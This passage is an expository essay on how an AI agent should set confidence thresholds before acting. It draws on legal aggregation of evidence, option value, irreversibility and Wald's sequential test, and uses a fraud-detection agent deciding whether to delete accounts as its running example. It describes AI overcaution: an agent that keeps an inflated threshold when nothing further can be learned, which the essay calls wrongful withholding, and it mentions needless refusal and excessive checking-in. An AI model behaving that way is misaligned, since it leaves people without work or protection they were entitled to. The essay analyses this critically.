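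*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu et al., 2026) applies this to voice assistants that place orders and unlock doors. Such an action is right only if the speaker was addressing the assistant, had the authority to give the command, and said what the assistant heard. If each condition is 95% likely and the three are independent, the probability that all hold is about 86%. Without independence, that probability still can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition, and here it can't fall below 85%, because the chance that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the three 5% chances of failure.

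Whether 86% is enough depends on the stakes. If the alternative to acting is asking the user a question, Latif and colleagues put the threshold at 1 − (effort of asking)/(gain + loss), the same formula as for escalation to a human. With a gain of 1 and an effort of 0.3, an action that loses 1 if wrong requires 85%, and an irreversible one that loses 10 requires 97%. At 86%, the assistant may therefore read out the weather but should not place the order. In one example, an assistant is 90% sure the user is talking to it, 85% sure who the user is, and 55% sure whether the house number was fifteen or fifty. The product is 42%, so it should ask. In tests on recorded audio, a separate decision step that weighed this kind of evidence reduced the share of overheard talk the assistant acted on from 41% to 7–10%. The assistant still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming users answered its questions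 successfully.

An agent that judges conditions one at a time is too bold, since each condition may pass a threshold that the combination fails. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, find the same problem in civil trials, where a plaintiff must show that her case is more likely true than not. A negligence claim requires both fault and causation. If each is 60% probable and they are independent, a court that checks them separately finds for the plaintiff, although the probability that the defendant was at fault and caused the harm is only 36%. Porat and Posner say it is uncertain to what extent courts combine the two probabilities.

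Alternatives produce the opposite error. A plaintiff with two independent claims at 40% each has a 64% chance of being right about at least one, but she normally loses both. Yet courts routinely combine alternatives that fall under a single element of a claim. If a parked car rolls downhill, the driver may have forgotten the brake, left the car out of gear or failed to turn the wheels against the curb, and a court can find him at fault without deciding which. Whether a plaintiff with two 40% theories wins can therefore depend on whether they fall under one element or count as separate claims.

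### Should charges add up?

Criminal courts also judge each charge alone. Harel and Porat's *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases* describes a defendant charged with pickpocketing and an unrelated rape. The probability that he committed each crime is 90%, and conviction requires 95%, so the court acquits him of both, although the probability that he committed at least one is 99%. Their earlier working paper, *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law* (2008), uses four charges at 90%, which leave a 0.01% chance that the defendant is innocent of all of them. Harel and Porat would let courts convict such a person of one unspecified offense and impose the penalty for the least serious, under strict conditions meant to stop prosecutors from abusing the rule.

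Aggregation can also help defendants. Currently, a court that finds each of two charges 95% probable convicts on both, although the probability that both are true is only 90%. Porat and Posner would convict the defendant only of the more serious charge.

These figures all assume that the charges are independent. If the pickpocketing and rape charges both rest on one witness, who is either telling the truth about both or lying about both, the chance that at least one charge is true is 90%, and the defendant should go free even under the new rule. A court that doesn't know how the charges depend on each other can say only that the chance is between 90% and 100%, so it can't tell whether its 95% threshold is met. *On the Inadmissibility of the Aggregated Probabilities Principle* (2014) argues that treating this dependence correctly would make the rule impractical, and doubts that the rule would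 reduce errors or costs. The objection about dependence is serious for courts, which seldom have the data to measure it, but weaker where an operator can count how often two kinds of suspicion turn out to be true together.

Porat and Posner also discuss the objections that prosecutors might find it too easy to bring many weak charges in place of one strong one, and that answering them all would burden the defense. Another objection is that a criminal record listing "rape or larceny" doesn't show what the person is being punished for. Porat and Posner reply that acquitting the defendant of both charges would hardly send a better message.

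Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that criminal courts have good reasons to consider charges separately, since jurors may give too much weight to earlier accusations and society may want to offer offenders a fresh start. They argue that these reasons are much weaker when an employer decides whether to keep someone, because losing a job is not like losing one's liberty. In their example, 2% of employees are harassers, and a harasser is ten times as likely as anyone else to be accused in a given period. One accusation raises the probability that an employee is a harasser to 17%. Accusations in three separate periods raise it to 95%, assuming that accusations are independent across periods both for harassers and for other employees. If a different supervisor handles each complaint and knows of no others, each correctly takes no action at 17%, and the organization keeps an employee who is 95% likely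 to be a harasser.

Unlike Harel and Porat's calculation, this one treats the accusations as signs of one underlying trait. Schauer and Zeckhauser also consider three charges that are each 10% likely to be true. If the charges are unrelated, the probability that at least one is true is 27%. If each is evidence that the same person is a harasser, the probability that he is one is 93%. That second figure doesn't establish that he committed any particular act. Schauer and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a person can have the trait even if every accusation against him is false, just as someone with heart disease can have chest pains from another cause. They think an employer can often accept this. For example, a bank that rejected an embezzler would not much regret it if he turned out to be innocent of the specific embezzlements he was accused of. But an operator that may delete accounts only for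 specific violations could not justify a deletion this way.

They also propose a way for an organization to remember weak accusations without punishing anyone for a single one. It borrows from championship bridge, where an official called a recorder notes complaints about cheating. In their version, a recorder outside the personnel department dismisses baseless complaints and passes on those more likely true than not. The recorder keeps the rest sealed until later complaints, discounted for any dependence between them, make it probable that at least one incident occurred. An account agent could likewise keep weak alerts on file without marking them as proof.

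### When witnesses respond to the rule

So far, the strength of the evidence has not depended on how the decision maker used it. Pei and Strulovici (2021) drop that assumption in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. In their model, a manager has two opportunities to commit an offense, and a different employee would witness each. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse him. They want offenders punished, but some also have private grudges or loyalties, and accusing him exposes them to retaliation, which is worse if he is acquitted. A judge who aggregates convicts if the probability that the manager committed at least one offense passes a threshold.

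When the punishment is very large compared with the gain from an offense, this rule defeats itself in four steps.

1. A single accusation cannot be enough to convict. If it were, two accusations would be more than enough and would lead to certain conviction. The manager would then never offend, and a judge who knew this would have no reason to convict anyone.
2. Since conviction takes two accusations, a second offense adds much more risk than a first. The manager commits one offense at most.
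3. An employee who has witnessed an offense can infer that the other employee saw nothing and is less likely to speak up. She would probably be accusing him alone and would face the worse retaliation, so she hesitates. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one did, which makes a false accusation safer. Accusations from people who saw an offense and from people who didn't become almost equally common, and the likelihood ratio of an accusation falls toward 1.
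4. Two accusations with ratios near 1 can bring the judge to the threshold only if she was almost there before anyone spoke. The manager therefore offends with a probability just below the threshold.

With a conviction threshold of 95%, he offends almost 95% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces offending to just under 10%, but then 90% of the people convicted are innocent.

If the judge considers each offense separately, each accusation raises the chance of conviction by the same amount. The manager then decides about each offense independently, and a witness can infer nothing about what the other one saw. Accusations keep a likelihood ratio of about R, which is larger when fewer people are inclined to accuse falsely. Pei and Strulovici (2020), an earlier version under the same title, firmly favored separate treatment in court. The 2021 version is more guarded, because separate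 treatment allows the manager to commit both offenses. If at most 5% of convictions may be wrongful, separate treatment does better than aggregation under its formula only when R is above 10.5. At an R of 20, the expected number of offenses is 0.74 under separate treatment and 0.95 under aggregation.

The result depends on punishment being severe, the offender planning around the rule, and witnesses being safer if he is convicted. If retaliation were equally bad after an acquittal and a conviction, witnesses would have no reason to guess what others will do. The 2020 version also shows that a milder punishment can make accusations informative again. One accusation may then be enough to convict, an offender who has risked one offense has more reason to commit another, and a witness can expect support from other witnesses. Fewer people offend, but those who do may offend more than once. In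 the same version, adding witnesses under severe punishment makes their combined reports less informative.

For an account agent, the model matters most when the evidence consists of complaints from users who fear retaliation by the account's owner. It matters less for signs such as a mismatched payment card, whose likelihood ratio does not fall just because the agent has started to add up signs. Fraudsters can still learn to avoid a sign they know the agent counts, so an operator should keep measuring the ratios after introducing a pooling rule.

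### Many weak arguments or one strong one?

Agents and people also have to combine arguments, for which nobody has measured any frequencies. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, argued that it is better to rely on many independent weak arguments than on one relatively strong one when the evidence is not clear-cut. He had previously looked for the single best argument on a question, but his opinions swung back and forth as new evidence came in. People whose views held up better seemed to draw on many considerations, including some he thought too weak to mention.

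Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's earnings. Graduates in these subjects earn more, well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills, and a hard degree signals intelligence to employers. Such subjects may also train people to test their beliefs, conventional wisdom supports the claim, and his contrarian friends had never attacked it. Each of these six arguments has an obvious reply. The graduates who earn more, for instance, might have been more able to begin with. But if each argument has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that they all fail is about 1.6%. Sinick put his confidence in the claim at only about 90%, partly because some of the replies overlap.

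The 1.6% is the chance that no argument survives. The remaining 98.4% isn't the credence the claim deserves, because a surviving weak argument makes the claim only somewhat more likely and doesn't establish it. His 90% is easier to defend. Starting from even odds, it requires a combined likelihood ratio of 9, which six independent arguments provide if each has a ratio of only about 1.44.

Likelihood ratios also show why a credence based on many arguments can be more stable than one based on a single argument. A single argument with a ratio of 9 supports the same 90% credence as the six weaker arguments together, but if it proves worthless, the credence falls back to 50%. If one of the six proves worthless, the credence falls only to 86%. Sinick thought this protection important because arguments outside mathematics and the hard sciences are often much weaker than they look. The protection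 disappears if all six arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption. In Sinick's own example, an investor likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic, talented people are joining and the idea seems good, but a market bubble could be producing all four impressions.

His critics objected that people can invent weak arguments for almost any position and easily ignore the weak arguments against their own. They also pointed out that someone surrounded by supporters of one side will hear many weak arguments for it and few for the other. Such a person might do better to compare the strongest argument on each side and ignore how many there are. Another objection was that a list of points doesn't show how the conclusion depends on them. Doubt about one point matters little if any of five points would establish the conclusion, but a great deal if all five must be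 true.

Sinick replied that he meant people to list the weak arguments on both sides and weigh them together, and to ask opponents for theirs when the stakes are high. A true claim should on the whole have more and stronger arguments for it than against it. He also suggested working out four to eight independent things one would expect to see if the claim were true, then checking for them. He answered that it is often unclear whether an argument's structure requires all its points to hold or only one. He conceded that selection and hidden dependence are serious weaknesses, and recommended using both methods together.

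His strongest reply is the one about predictions, because a prediction can fail in a way that an argument made up to support a conclusion usually can't. If a clever person would have produced the same argument whether or not the claim was true, its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the ratios of a hundred such arguments still gives 1.

### Reasons that someone went looking for

Selection weakens factual evidence in the same way. Suppose an investigator wants an account deleted, searches it for signs of fraud and reports one. Each possible sign appears on 30% of fraudulent accounts and 10% of honest ones, independently as before. If the investigator checked a single sign chosen in advance, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If he could report any sign he found, the agent has to consider how often such a search finds at least one sign on each kind of account.

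| Signs searched | Finds at least one on a fraudulent account | Finds at least one on an honest account | Ratio of "I found a sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.14 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.005 |

An investigator's report of one sign is almost worthless if he searched through fifty possible signs to find it, because he would have found something on nearly any account he examined. This is true even if the sign is real and he described it accurately. The same sign would have had a likelihood ratio of 3 if the agent had checked for that sign alone.

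The agent can judge the case more accurately if it also learns which signs the investigator looked for and didn't find. A missing sign has a ratio of 70% to 90%, or about 0.78, so it counts slightly in the owner's favor. If the investigator checked ten signs and found exactly one, the combined ratio is 0.31, and the agent's credence should fall from 10% to about 3%. Five signs are also much weaker evidence if they come from a long list. The earlier figure of 96.4% assumes that the investigator checked five signs and found them all. If the investigator checked twenty and found five, the agent's credence should be only 38%.

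Schauer and Zeckhauser's general formula makes the same allowance, because it counts periods without an accusation as well as periods with one. Suppose a harasser has a 30% chance of being accused in any period and other employees have a 3% chance. Three accusations in three periods then give a 95% probability that the employee is a harasser, as in their example, but three accusations in ten periods give about 68%.

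When the agent has a complete record of hits and misses, the investigator's motive no longer matters, because the agent can calculate the ratio itself. If it receives only the hits, it should ask for the list of checks, or run a fixed list of its own that it drew up before looking at the account. If it can do neither, it has to estimate how likely it would be to receive such a report about an honest customer.

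## How much higher should the threshold be when an action cannot be undone?

An agent that has combined its warning signs correctly can have a credence above a threshold of 0.95 and still be wrong to delete the account today. The formula C/(B + C) compares deleting the account now with never deleting it. Often the agent could also wait, learn more, and delete the account next week if the evidence still supports it. Permanent deletion gives up the chance to learn first, and the agent should count that loss against deleting now. Economists call the gain from keeping such a choice open "option value".

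### Land and factories

Arrow and Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a closely related argument the same year. Fisher restates the idea in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) for a planner who can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period the planner learns which use is better.

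Suppose that in the second period developed land will be worth either 10 units more than wild land or 10 units less, with equal probability. A planner who has kept the land wild will develop it then only if that turns out to be better, and so gains 10 units half the time and loses nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 5 units, and developing now is better only if it brings at least 5 extra units in the first period. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average, a difference of zero, would recommend developing now for even a tiny gain in the first period. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, calculated this way.

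The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. In Fisher's summary of their model, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Suppose the factory costs $1,000, a widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue from building now is worth $1,100, so the firm would make $100 on average. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, and the revenue will then be worth $1,650. A 50% chance of a $650 profit next year is worth about $295 today, so the firm should wait, even though building now is profitable on average. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than about $642, which means the expected revenue has to be more than about 1.7 times the cost.

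The general rule in Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth.

### The threshold for a deletion that can wait

Suppose the account agent will receive a decisive check next week, such as proof of who really opened the account. Waiting for it loses a fraction *d* of the benefit of a right deletion. If *d* is 0.1, a fraudster will do a tenth of the preventable harm before the check arrives. At credence *p*, the two choices are worth:

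delete now: *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C

wait for the check: *p* × (1 − *d*) × B

Waiting has no loss term because the agent will delete the account only if the check confirms the fraud. Deleting now is at least as good when *p* × *d* × B is at least (1 − *p*) × C. This is Bernanke's rule again, with the cost of deferring on one side and the value of the information, which is the expected loss from a wrong deletion, on the other. Rearranged, it gives a new threshold:

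*p* ≥ C / (C + *d*B)

If B = 1 and C = 19, as before, and each independent warning sign has a ratio of 3, the agent needs the following evidence to delete at once.

| Share of the benefit lost by waiting (*d*) | Threshold for deleting now | Odds needed | Warning signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 38 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.987 | 76 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 190 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 1,900 | 9 |

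Halving the loss from delay doubles the odds the agent needs before acting. If waiting causes no loss, the threshold is 1 and the agent should always wait for the check.

As before, 27 of every 28 accounts with five signs are fraudulent, and deleting all 28 immediately gains 8 units. Waiting gains 27 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the benefit lost by waiting. That is 24.3 units if *d* is 0.1 but only 2.7 if *d* is 0.9. The two choices gain the same amount when *d* is about 0.70, so the agent should delete the accounts at once if *d* is higher than that and otherwise wait.

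For a single account with five signs and a *d* of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.87 and deleting now is worth 0.29, so the option to wait adds 0.58. The check avoids an expected loss of 0.68 from deleting an honest account, but the delay reduces the benefit by 0.10. The environmental and investment versions of option value therefore differ here, although Fisher argues that they are formally equivalent. The environmental version is the value of the information once the agent has decided to wait, which is 0.68, while the investment version subtracts the loss from the delay, which gives 0.58. The two are equal only if the agent would not have deleted the account today even with no prospect of learning more.

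*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the environmental version of option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information shrinks as the agent becomes surer. At a credence of 99.9%, even a perfect check saves an expected loss of only 0.019, so a delay that loses 2% of the benefit loses more than the check saves.

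### When the extra caution should lapse

The only reason for the extra caution is that the decision maker might learn more by waiting. Fisher states explicitly that without this prospect, postponing would gain nothing. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD also treats a chance to learn as a necessary third element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Suppose the account agent has checked every record it can obtain and will receive nothing further. It will have the same evidence next week, so its threshold should return to 0.95. If it keeps the threshold at 0.995 because deletion is permanent, it will spare all 252 accounts with five signs in the earlier example and give up the net gain of 72 units. This is wrongful withholding, although it will look prudent to anyone who reviews the accounts one by one.

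More often the agent will be unsure whether new evidence is coming. For the 28 accounts with five signs and a *d* of 0.1, waiting gains 24.3 if the check arrives. If it doesn't, the agent must decide late on the old evidence, and deleting all 28 then gains only 5.3. Since deleting them today gains 8, waiting is better only if the check has at least a 14% chance of arriving. Even a fairly unlikely check can justify a delay that loses little, but a vague hope of new evidence isn't enough when the loss would be large.

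Waiting also helps only if the evidence will arrive without the action. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would, since their planner learns about the future with time, whether or not she develops the land. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes the opposite case. A company that waits can watch the technology improve, but it learns how AI works in its own business only by running a pilot. If an account agent will learn nothing unless it writes to the owner, it should either write or decide now, because waiting alone won't help.

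The same paper repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that a later decision counts as an option only if the decision maker has a credible right to make it. An agent whose session ends tonight, and whose notes nobody will read, doesn't have a choice between deleting the account now and deleting it next week, because if it waits, it will never delete the account.

Even evidence that is certain to arrive may not be worth waiting for. Suppose the agent has found five signs of fraud and can check only for a sixth. If the sign is present, the odds of fraud rise from 27:1 to 81:1. If it is missing, they fall to 21:1 (a credence of 95.5%). The agent will delete the account either way, so it gains nothing by checking first. A single check can justify a delay here only if one of its possible results would bring the odds below 19:1. If two further signs were both missing, the odds would fall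 to about 16:1, so a series of checks could change the decision.

Finally, the delay may destroy the benefit. If the fraudster will empty every linked account by tomorrow, *d* is close to 1 and the threshold is close to 0.95 again, even though a perfect check is coming.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects automated agents that learn by trial and error. In one test, an agent orders stock for a shop on Monday and again on Thursday. The cheap supplier stops taking orders before a better demand forecast arrives on Thursday, while a more expensive supplier charges the same price on both days. The agent should therefore settle the cheap order on Monday and leave the expensive one until Thursday. Liu and colleagues prove that deferring a choice that will remain available is optimal whenever the expected gain from new information is at least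 as large as the most that could be lost by waiting.

They then added a surcharge for late orders from the expensive supplier. Once it passed about 0.54 per unit, ordering early became the best choice in some situations, and always deferring lost more value as the surcharge rose. Agents trained to always defer did better than agents allowed to make worthwhile early orders when the surcharge was 0 or 0.5, but worse at every surcharge tested from 1 upward. Always deferring can help an agent with limited training because the agent has fewer choices to learn about. At a surcharge of 1, agents that always deferred outscored agents free to place any early order, although the rule sometimes excluded the best choice, but this advantage also disappeared as the surcharge rose.

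### When waiting is irreversible too

In environmental policy, people often use irreversibility as a reason to act sooner. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace the precautionary principle to international agreements from the mid-1980s onward. Under the version in the Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. A government that follows this rule acts because waiting could cause permanent damage, but its aim is the same as that of Arrow and Fisher's planner, who holds back from permanent development to keep a choice open.

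In climate policy, both delaying and acting can have irreversible consequences. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that delays cutting emissions can't fully make up for it later, but cutting them may mean spending money it can't recover. The OECD uses the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, to show that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Economists including Charles Kolstad, Alistair and David Ulph, and Robert Pindyck have studied how these two kinds of irreversibility interact in climate policy.

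A small extension of the account example shows how they can offset each other. Suppose the agent can repair part of the harm if it discovers that a deletion was wrong, and let *e* be the fraction of the loss C that remains after the repair. A completely irreversible deletion has an *e* of 1. If the decisive check arrives next week whatever the agent does, deleting now is worth *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × *e* × C, and waiting is worth the same as before. The agent should delete now if:

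odds of fraud ≥ (*e* × C) / (*d* × B)

The agent needed odds of C/B when it had no prospect of learning more. The prospect of learning multiplies those odds by *e*/*d*. The threshold therefore rises if a larger share of the harm is permanent when the agent wrongly deletes than when it wrongly waits, and falls if the share is smaller.

| Share of the harm from a wrong deletion that is permanent (*e*) | Share of the benefit lost by waiting (*d*) | Odds needed | Threshold |
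|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 38 | 0.974 |
| 100% | 100% | 19 | 0.950 |
| 50% | 50% | 19 | 0.950 |
| 50% | 100% | 9.5 | 0.905 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.9 | 0.655 |

If deletion and delay are both completely irreversible, the two effects cancel and the threshold is 0.95, the same as if the agent could never learn anything. A wrong deletion is still nineteen times as bad as a missed one, but the ratio of C to B already includes that difference. The table also shows that when nothing can repair a wrong deletion, the prospect of learning can raise the threshold above 0.95 or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because waiting can't lose more than the whole benefit.

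How fast the evidence arrives also matters, because *d* depends on how much harm occurs before it arrives. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. In the account example, the first case corresponds to a small *d* and the second to a large one.

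### Choices of degree

Deleting an account is an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that for such choices, if an agent should wait when it expects a little information, it should also wait when it expects more, as long as waiting leaves both options open. He calls this result trivial. The effect of expecting more information is harder to determine when the agent chooses how much to do, as when a planner decides how many acres of farmland to pave.

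Epstein's condition for these cases depends on how the value of doing slightly more in the first period varies with the agent's belief after the news arrives. Better information spreads the agent's possible beliefs further apart, toward certainty either way, without changing their average. If the graph of value against belief bends upward, this spread raises the average value of doing more, so the agent should do more now. If the graph bends downward, the agent should do less. If it bends upward in some places and downward in others, the prospect of better information can favor doing more or less, depending on what the information is.

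For farmland, the condition implies, as expected, that the prospect of better information leads the planner to leave more land unpaved. An extra unpaved acre has value later if she turns out to want farmland, and if she turns out to want roads, she can pave it then. Its later value therefore never falls below zero, which makes the curve bend upward. Epstein also shows that some losses of information don't change how much she should pave today. Suppose two different reports would each lead her to pave more land in the second period. If she will instead receive one vague report that could mean either, she should still pave the same amount today.

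Savings don't follow the same pattern. A person who will soon learn more about her investments won't necessarily spend less until then, even though spending is irreversible. Better information makes her savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also leaves her better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, she saves more if her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer, is below 1, and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the information doesn't change how much she saves.

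The effect can be small. Suppose a person values all periods equally, and her savings earn nothing in the first period and then either double or halve, with equal probability. With a risk aversion of 2, she should save 67.9% of her wealth if she will learn nothing beforehand and 67.6% if she will learn the return before she invests. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the figures are 68.0% and 68.6%.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the usual expectation that the prospect of learning favors flexibility, and argues that it holds more widely than economists generally recognize. The expectation holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. It fails when people are reluctant to shift spending from one period to another, which in Epstein's model is the same as being highly risk-averse.

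### Does irreversibility always demand a much higher threshold?

Some recent writing about AI agents turns these results into a general rule. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) cites Dixit and Pindyck and concludes that rationality under irreversibility "demands a substantially elevated threshold for action". Li's summary of their theory limits it to commitments whose timing the decision maker controls, but the conclusion drops that condition. One of Li's examples is a $500 million trade executed with a single keystroke. Nobody can undo the trade, but the price that makes it worthwhile may last only seconds. The trader should demand good evidence because $500 million is at stake, and option value gives little reason to demand more.

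Li also argues that systems built to maximize expected value will commit too early, because they treat an irreversible decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of an agent that compares only "delete" and "never delete". But Arrow and Fisher's planner also maximizes expected value, counting both periods, and Fisher points out that the result doesn't depend on aversion to risk. An agent can avoid the mistake by adding "wait and see" to its options.

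An agent that always raises the threshold for irreversible actions can also count the same harm twice. The loss from a wrong deletion is 19 largely because the deletion is permanent, so the threshold of 0.95 already reflects that permanence. Raising it to 0.995 for the same reason, when there is nothing left to learn, is an error. To justify the higher threshold, better evidence must be likely to arrive and be worth what the agent must give up to get it.

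An irreversible action does not always need a high threshold. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to email a customer a reminder about a bill that may be unpaid. It can't take the email back, but a needless reminder does little harm, so let B be 1 and C be 0.1. The threshold is then 9%. If the agent could check the payment records tomorrow, but the delay would lose half the benefit, option value raises the threshold to 17%. The agent should still send the email on quite weak evidence. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as one factor to assess alongside severity and the model's confidence, and they note that an action can do serious harm even if someone can compensate for it afterwards.

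*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when a tool-using agent may act, also keeps reversibility separate from how bad an error would be. The agent multiplies its chance of error by the estimated consequences, and it may not act directly if the result is above a set limit. Reversibility affects which alternatives it can consider. For instance, the agent may try a reversible change in a test environment, but it can't test an irreversible commitment this way and can ask for approval instead. It then chooses among the available alternatives by weighing each one's remaining risk against its cost. This fits the economics fairly well, because a delay is worthwhile only if the agent can use it to improve the decision.

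AI developers and researchers have reason to worry both about agents acting too readily and about agents being too cautious. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. It also warns against refusing reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms and against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. *Designing for Doubt* argues that common benchmarks encourage agents to act too readily, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail can score as well as one that checked. The paper acknowledges that needless refusal is also a failure.

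As a remedy, it proposes that the agent pause and that it must name what is missing, such as a required detail, confirmation that an earlier step worked, or permission for the action. To confirm an earlier step, the agent runs one limited check, continues if that settles the matter, and otherwise hands the task to someone else. The naming requirement is a practical test for option value, because an agent that can't name anything probably has nothing to learn by waiting. If it also has nobody to hand the decision to, it should go back to comparing its credence with C/(B + C).

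## How long should an agent go on collecting evidence?

After each new piece of evidence, an agent has to decide again whether to delete the account, close the case or run another check. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for such choices during the Second World War, intending it for the inspection of manufactured goods.

### Wald's test

Most of the evidence so far could only point toward fraud, but a real check can come out either way. Suppose each new check on an account gives an unfavorable result with probability 3/4 if the account is fraudulent and 1/4 if it is honest, independently of the other checks. An unfavorable result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a favorable one 1/3, so one of each cancel out. The agent needs to remember only the lead, the number of unfavorable results minus the number of favorable ones.

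Wald's rule, the sequential probability ratio test, has four steps:

1. Start a running likelihood ratio at 1, and choose an upper boundary above 1 and a lower boundary below 1.
2. Run a check and multiply the running ratio by the likelihood ratio of the result.
3. If the running ratio has reached the upper boundary, accept the claim and stop. If it has reached the lower boundary, reject the claim and stop.
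4. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If an agent starts with a credence of 10% and deletes the account at 95%, the evidence must multiply its odds by at least 171, which is its upper boundary. A lead of four gives a running ratio of 81, and a lead of five gives 243. The agent therefore deletes the account when the lead reaches five, at a credence of 96.4%.

On a fraudulent account, the lead rises by one with probability 3/4 and falls by one with probability 1/4, which is an average gain of half a point per check. The agent therefore needs 10 checks on average to gain five points. On an honest account the lead tends to fall, but a run of bad luck can still carry it up to five. Let *h* be the probability that it ever gains one point. Either the first check raises it, with probability 1/4, or the first check lowers it and it must then gain two points, one after the other:

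*h* = 1/4 + 3/4 × *h*²

The applicable solution is *h* = 1/3, the probability of ever gaining one point. An honest account must gain five points to reach the threshold, so the probability that it ever does is (1/3)⁵, or 1/243.

With no lower boundary, the agent would keep checking the other 242 honest accounts forever. Suppose it closes the case when favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones by three. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, gives exact formulas for checks of this kind. The agent now deletes 1 in 252 honest accounts and wrongly closes the case on 3.7% of the fraudulent ones. It runs an average of 9.4 checks on fraudulent accounts and 5.9 on honest ones. An agent that fixed the number of checks in advance would need 19 on every account to keep both error rates as low.

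*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that among all tests whose two error rates are no higher, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, both when the claim is true and when it is false. The lecture notes call this unexpectedly strong because it means that no such test can save checks on honest accounts by spending more on fraudulent ones. The proof assumes that there are exactly two possibilities, that the agent knows how probable each result is under both, and that the results are independent and equally informative. It also covers only the average, and a single account can take far more than 19 checks.

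### How the cost of a check sets the boundaries

Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem takes the two error rates as given. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead derived the best rule from the costs of making observations and of choosing the wrong action. At each stage, the decision maker can stop and act or make another observation. Continuing is worthwhile if the expected loss from stopping now is greater than the cost of another observation plus the expected loss after it, assuming the best choices from then on. When there are two actions and every observation costs the same, the best rule is a pair of constant boundaries.

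The table gives the best boundaries for the account agent, with the same payoffs as before. The loss from each check is in the same units as the payoffs and includes any harm that happens while the check runs.

| Cost of one check | Close the case at odds of | Delete at odds of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1:729 (0.1%) | 6,561:1 (99.98%) |
| 0.01 | 1:27 (3.6%) | 729:1 (99.9%) |
| 0.1 | 1:1 (50%) | 81:1 (98.8%) |
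| 0.3 | no check is worth its cost | 19:1 (95%) |

When checks require few resources, option value raises the threshold well above 0.95, as it did when the agent was waiting for a single decisive check. As checks require more resources, the threshold falls toward 0.95 but never below it.

The lower boundary moves too. At a cost of 0.1 per check, the agent should close the case even at a credence of 50%, since it would probably have to pay for many more checks before it could delete the account. An agent that starts at 10% shouldn't run even the first check if each costs more than about 0.023. The agent should ignore money already spent on checks. According to the lecture notes, that money is lost whatever the agent does next, and the next check may still be worth its price.

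### Looking at the evidence after every result

The agent looks at the total after every check and stops as soon as the total is high enough. This may seem suspicious, because almost any account might look guilty at some moment if the agent looked often enough.

With likelihood ratios, the answer is no. On an honest account, the next check multiplies the running ratio by 3 with probability 1/4 and by 1/3 with probability 3/4. The average multiplier is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, so the running ratio of honest accounts averages 1 after any number of checks, and it can't be negative. If more than 1 in 171 of them ever reached 171, an agent that stopped each one there would have an average above 1, which is impossible. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality. For the account agent it reads:

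chance that an honest account ever reaches the threshold ≤ starting odds / threshold odds

Here the bound is (1/9)/19, or 1/171, however many checks the agent runs. The true figure is lower, 1/243, because the running ratio jumps from 81 to 243 and never equals 171.

The share of deletions that are wrong is a third figure, one in 28. If the agent never closes a case, then out of a million accounts, all 100,000 fraudulent ones and about 3,700 of the 900,000 honest ones eventually reach the threshold and are deleted. A credence of 96.4% implies the same error rate, so stopping at the first opportunity has not distorted the agent's credence.

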